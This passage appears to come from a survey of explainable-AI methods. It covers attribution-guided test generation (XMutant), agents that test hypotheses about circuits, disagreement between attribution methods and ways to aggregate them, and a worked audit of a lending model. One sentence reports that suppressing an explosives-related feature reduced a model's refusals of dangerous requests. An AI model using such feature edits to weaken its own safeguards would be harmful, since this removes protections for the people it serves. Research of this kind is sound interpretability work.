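The comparison program, DeepJanus, makes the same kinds of change but chooses the part at random, and usually the direction too. These are the percentages of starting inputs that each program turned into failures:

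| Target model | Changes tried per input | DeepJanus | XMutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 20 | 10% | 31% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 100 | 32% | 76% |
| Digits | 200 | 15% | 77% |
| Digits | 1,000 | 70% | 99% |
| Driving | 10 | 51% | 87% |
| Driving | 40 | 95% | 95% |

(XMutant's figures are for one of the best settings on each task.)

The abstract's figure of up to 125 per cent more failures than the baseline comes from the digit tests, about halfway through the permitted number of changes. By the end, the lead had shrunk to about 40 per cent in the digit tests and disappeared in the driving tests. Attribution therefore mainly helped the program find failures sooner.

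It is also unclear how much of the gain on digits came from attribution. When XMutant used attribution to choose which point to move but moved it in a random direction, it made the classifier fail on 47 per cent of digits after 400 changes, compared with 35 per cent for DeepJanus. When it also moved the point towards the area with high attribution scores, the failure rate was 94 per cent. Repeated moves towards one place add up instead of partly cancelling out as random moves do, so a program that chose a consistent direction without attribution might also have done well. In the driving tests, bending the road towards the side with lower scores worked about as well as bending it towards the side with higher scores.

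The attribution method also has to be fast. LIME found many failures in the reviews but made each step take more than 200 times as long. The gradient methods lengthened each step by between 16 and 147 per cent.

Automated checks and human judges rated about 89 per cent or more of XMutant's inputs as valid. For digits, "valid" means only that people could read the image as some digit. Ten judges recognised the intended digit in about 70 per cent of the images. The others had become illegible or looked like a different digit, so the classifier's answer was not clearly wrong. DeepJanus's images scored lower on both measures.

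XMutant produces a collection of failures, and someone would still have to work out a rule from them. A useful safeguard in this combination is that a poor attribution can waste tests but cannot change the result of a test that the program actually runs.

### Agents that test hypotheses about components

Internal analysis often produces a hypothesis about what one part of a network does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE that forms and tests such hypotheses. They tried it on 84 small transformers that carry out short, known programs, so the researchers knew the role of each of the 163 components. The agent receives the circuit and examines one component at a time:

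1. It writes and runs code to record the component's activations on example inputs.
2. It proposes what the component does.
3. It plans an intervention on the component, states which result would support or refute the hypothesis, and runs the experiment. After a refutation it tries again, with up to three hypotheses per component.

One of the models calculates the fraction of letters so far that are *x*. For the sequence *c*, *x*, *a*, it returns 0, ½ and ⅓. The agent noticed that one component's activations differed in size between *x* and other letters, and proposed that the component detects *x*. It then planned to swap the activations for an *x* with those for another letter. If the hypothesis was right, the fractions should change as if the letters themselves had been swapped. This resembles a counterfactual edit, except that the agent changes activations instead of the input.

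Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four language models:

| Language model | Right type of role | Right description of the whole task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

Always guessing the most common of the five role types would have scored 44 per cent. The agents' more detailed descriptions of components were less accurate, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1 on average.

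The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they more often went wrong when checking those hypotheses. One agent, studying a model that detects spam keywords, proposed that a component combined information from earlier words, but its planned experiment did not test that part of the claim. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but almost half of its code failed to run. Removing the checking step lowered accuracy on the whole task from 83 to 69 per cent for Gemini and from 75 to 65 per cent for Claude, but by only a few points for the other two models.

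Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, using the same Claude model. It described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE did, although it intervened on the target model in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. An agent can therefore correctly describe what a circuit computes without learning how the circuit computes it.

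The agents' results varied more on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Claude correctly described eight of the circuit's ten components and GPT-5.4 described six correctly, but Gemini got seven wrong. Gemini often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's activations correlated with the answer, even though intervening on it had little effect.

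In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use generated inputs to test descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Their agent starts with a description based on the texts that activate a feature most. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them all, and revises the description using the prompts where the prediction was wrong.

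One feature was originally described as "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the tests showed that it responded mainly to informal French phrasing. For another feature, the agent could not decide whether to describe it as responding to code and equations or to medical research terms, so it reported that no single description was adequate.

The overall results are less convincing than these examples. A revised description ranked first for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original description competed against up to four revised ones. With four revisions, all as good as the original, a revised one would come first 80 per cent of the time by chance. The agent also used the same measures to guide its revisions and to rank the results. A fairer comparison would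 choose one revised description and test it against the original on new prompts.

Even an accurate description of when a feature activates does not show what the feature does. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando therefore also suppressed a feature linked to questions about explosives, and the model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request. It still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless ones normally. This is direct evidence that the feature affects refusals, although they tested only a few prompts.

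### When explanations disagree

Attribution methods often give different explanations of the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and whether each raised or lowered the output. Nearly all thought it meaningless to compare the scores themselves, since LIME and SHAP measure different things.

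Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap\text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Suppose one method ranks an applicant's top three features as income, debts and age, while another ranks them as debts, income and length of employment. The methods share two of the three features, so feature agreement is ⅔. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, so it is 0. Sign agreement counts shared features with the same direction of effect, so it is ⅓ if the methods agree that income lowered the output but disagree about the direction for debts. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and direction, so it is also 0. The other two measures compare how the methods order any features the user chooses,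 using either a standard rank correlation or the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

They applied six methods to models that process tables, text and images. For a network that rated criminal defendants using seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position.

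For images, the rank correlation depended heavily on the size of the scored parts. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments, had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) explores a related remedy for text summaries by explaining them one segment at a time.

In a separate study, 25 people compared conflicting explanations. They chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that included it, and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input in only 7 per cent. Their reasons included the method's theory or publication date, and whether the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way of deciding, and only two suggested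 measuring which explanation was more faithful.

Conflicting scores can both be correct, as when lender A's scores changed with the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore advises users to check that both methods score the same output and divide the input into the same parts, then to compare how they define a feature's contribution. Users can learn something about the model from a disagreement only after they have ruled out such differences.

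Intuition is a poor way to choose between explanations. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, note that when a heatmap of an image looks wrong, the flaw may be in the model or in the explanation. A heatmap can also look sensible but be an unfaithful explanation of a flawed model. They grouped the methods for evaluating explanations in 362 publications into 41 kinds and found no agreed standard. Users can at least test specific claims. If one heatmap highlights a bird's beak and another highlights the branch beneath it, a user can replace each with realistic background and see which change affects the classification.

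### Averaging explanations

Another response to disagreement is to average the scores. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, prove how much this can help. Let $Q$ be the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs. Their result for a weighted average is

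$$Q(\text{average})=\text{weighted average of the }Q\text{s}-\text{spread},$$

where the spread measures how much the explanations' predictions vary around those of the average.

Averaging two methods' predictions cancels errors in opposite directions but not errors the methods share. Suppose that removing a feature lowers a model's output by 4. If one method predicts a fall of 2 and the other a fall of 6, each has a squared error of 4, but their average is exactly right. If they predict falls of 5 and 7, their squared errors are 1 and 9, and their average of 6 has a squared error of 4, which is worse than the better method alone.

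Decker and colleagues therefore fit the weights separately for each prediction. They alter the image 50 times, choose the weights that best predict the changes in output, and check them on 200 new alterations. For the image classifier ResNet18, the error was 2.92 with the best single method, 2.93 with a plain average and 2.60 with the fitted average. The improvement came from running more tests and using them to correct the scores, not from agreement between the methods. Decker and colleagues also warn that a weakness common to all the methods will carry over into the average.

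A plain average can also hide a conflict. If two methods give a feature a score of *v* and a third gives it −2*v*, the average is zero, although the feature is important according to all three. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) instead averages the features' ranks and applies a penalty when the signs differ, so the feature keeps some importance, but less than if the methods had agreed on the sign.

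*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) goes further and trains the target model so that attribution methods agree about it. This may be convenient for users, but it makes agreement less informative, because the developer has trained the model to produce it. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) objects that such remedies assume consensus is always desirable and achievable.

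### Choosing a method for each user

People may also need different explanations because they have different questions. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) propose a framework called Holistic Explainable AI, which covers the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's outputs, its quality and the way explanations reach the user. They wrote 112 questions and matched them to methods and to three groups of users: domain experts, data analysts and data scientists.

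A language-model agent would choose the methods, run them and adapt the answer to the user. A doctor who asks what small change would alter a prediction would get a slightly changed case for which the model gives a different prediction, while a data scientist who asks where the model goes wrong would get an analysis of its errors.

Paterakis and colleagues call their approach "yet untested". They did not build the system, and they provide no code or user study. They count how many of their own questions existing software and their proposal can each answer, but the proposal's count reflects only what it is meant to cover. In AuditBench, the investigator often failed to use helpful tools or act on the evidence they provided, and an agent that selects explanations could fail in the same way.

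### When agreement is evidence

Suppose an analyst suspects that a lending model penalises applicants who mention a career break. Call this hypothesis $H$, the test results $T$ and the result of a second method $M$. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid T,M)}{P(\text{not }H\mid T,M)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(T\mid H)}{P(T\mid\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(M\mid T,H)}{P(M\mid T,\text{not }H)}.$$

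The analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the hypothesis is true, a probability of 20 per cent. The test results are ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so the odds become 10 to 4, or 71 per cent. If an independent method then produces a result that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true, the odds become 30 to 4, or 88 per cent.

Now suppose the second method is KernelSHAP, calculated from the same test results. The results determine the scores, so given those results, the scores are equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. The last factor is 1 and the probability stays at 71 per cent. The scores may still help the analyst notice a pattern, as relevance patching may have done for GPT-5.1 in Pando, but they are not additional evidence.

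Many cases fall between these two. KernelSHAP might run new tests but fill in missing features in the same unrealistic way, so one mistake affects both results. Other methods agree for mathematical reasons. Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley must give the same scores for lenders A and B, so a match confirms only that the analyst did the arithmetic correctly. Krishna and colleagues likewise found that plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input.

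A useful check is whether the second method could have contradicted the first. If the independent method had instead produced a result three times as likely under the alternative, the probability would have fallen from 71 to 45 per cent.

The factor of three also needs justification, and experiments with planted behaviour can provide an estimate. If a tool flags 60 per cent of the features that models use and 20 per cent of those they ignore, a flag favours the hypothesis by 3 to 1. The estimate may be wrong for a model without planted behaviour, and it applies only if the tool's mistakes are unrelated to those of the earlier tests.

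### Investigating one puzzling output

Suppose a bank uses a language model to read application forms and covering letters. It refuses Ms Novak, who has a good income and a clean credit record. Her letter has 12 sentences, one of which mentions a two-year career break. An analyst could investigate in this order:

1. **Repeat the test.** The analyst submits the same application 30 times. If the model approves it in most of the runs, the hypothesis that it consistently refuses this application is wrong, and the analyst should study why the answer varies.
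2. **Find a likely cause.** The analyst deletes each sentence in turn. For a document of several hundred sentences, a gradient method would be a quicker way to make a shortlist. Suppose both approaches point to the career break. If the model still refuses her when the whole letter is missing, the letter is not necessary for the refusal and the analyst should look at the form.
3. **Make a counterfactual edit.** The analyst replaces the career break with two years of ordinary employment and, as a control, rewords an unrelated sentence. If the refusals continue after the first edit, the career break was not necessary. It might still be one of two sufficient causes, so the analyst should also edit it together with the next sentence on the shortlist. If the control edit stops the refusals too, the model may simply be sensitive to small changes in wording.
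4. **Compare rival explanations.** The model might object to any gap in employment, or it might infer that Ms Novak has children. The analyst writes letters about breaks for study or military service, and letters that mention children but no break. If the model accepts the breaks and refuses the parents, the hypothesis about career breaks is wrong.
5. **Test a rule on other applicants.** Suppose the results favour the hypothesis about breaks. The analyst writes down the rule that adding a career break turns an approval into a refusal, then draws 60 approved applications at random and adds one to each. A single approval refutes the rule as an exceptionless claim, and many approvals would mean that something else about Ms Novak's application also mattered. If the model refuses all 60, the rule probably fails for less than about 5 per cent of similar applications.

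Ms Novak could get a useful answer after the third step, and the bank could identify a general problem after the fifth. Neither result needs internal analysis, which would take longer.

Internal analysis becomes worth the effort when the remaining explanations predict the same result on every test the analyst can run, and it matters which one is correct. Suppose the bank retrains the model, which now approves all 60 altered applications. The model may have stopped penalising career breaks, or it may have learned to approve only letters that resemble the tests. Varying the letters would be a quick first check, but the analyst can't try every wording.

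With access to both versions, the analyst could look for activations in the original model that represent a career break and suppress them. If these activations cause the refusals, the model should then approve more of the affected applicants. If the refusals continue, or if suppressing unrelated activations increases approvals just as much, the result does not support that hypothesis, and the analyst may have found the wrong activations.

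If the intervention works, the analyst can locate the corresponding activations in the retrained model and repeat the intervention on real applications that mention a break. If suppressing these activations turns refusals into approvals, the model probably still penalises career breaks in some letters. If suppressing them changes nothing, that is weaker evidence, because the retrained model might use a different part of the network to penalise breaks.
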